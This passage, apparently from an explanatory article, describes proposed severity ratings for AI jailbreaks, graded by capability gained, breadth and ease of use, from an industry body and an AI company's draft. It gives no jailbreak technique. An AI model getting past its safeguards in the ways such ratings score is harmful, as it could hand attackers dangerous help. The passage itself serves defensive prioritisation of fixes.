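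The price of finding a jailbreak also doesn't measure how much harm it allows. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, November 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes several leading AI companies, had proposed a severity rating modelled on the scoring system for software flaws. It grades a jailbreak by how much capability the attacker gains, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Anthropic has also published an early draft of a severity framework, developed with partners in its cybersecurity programme. Such ratings could separate a jailbreak that produces rude jokes from one that reliably helps with a weapon, even if both cost $58 to find. Each rating applies to a single jailbreak, so a company could use the ratings to decide what to fix first, but they don't show which model is safest.
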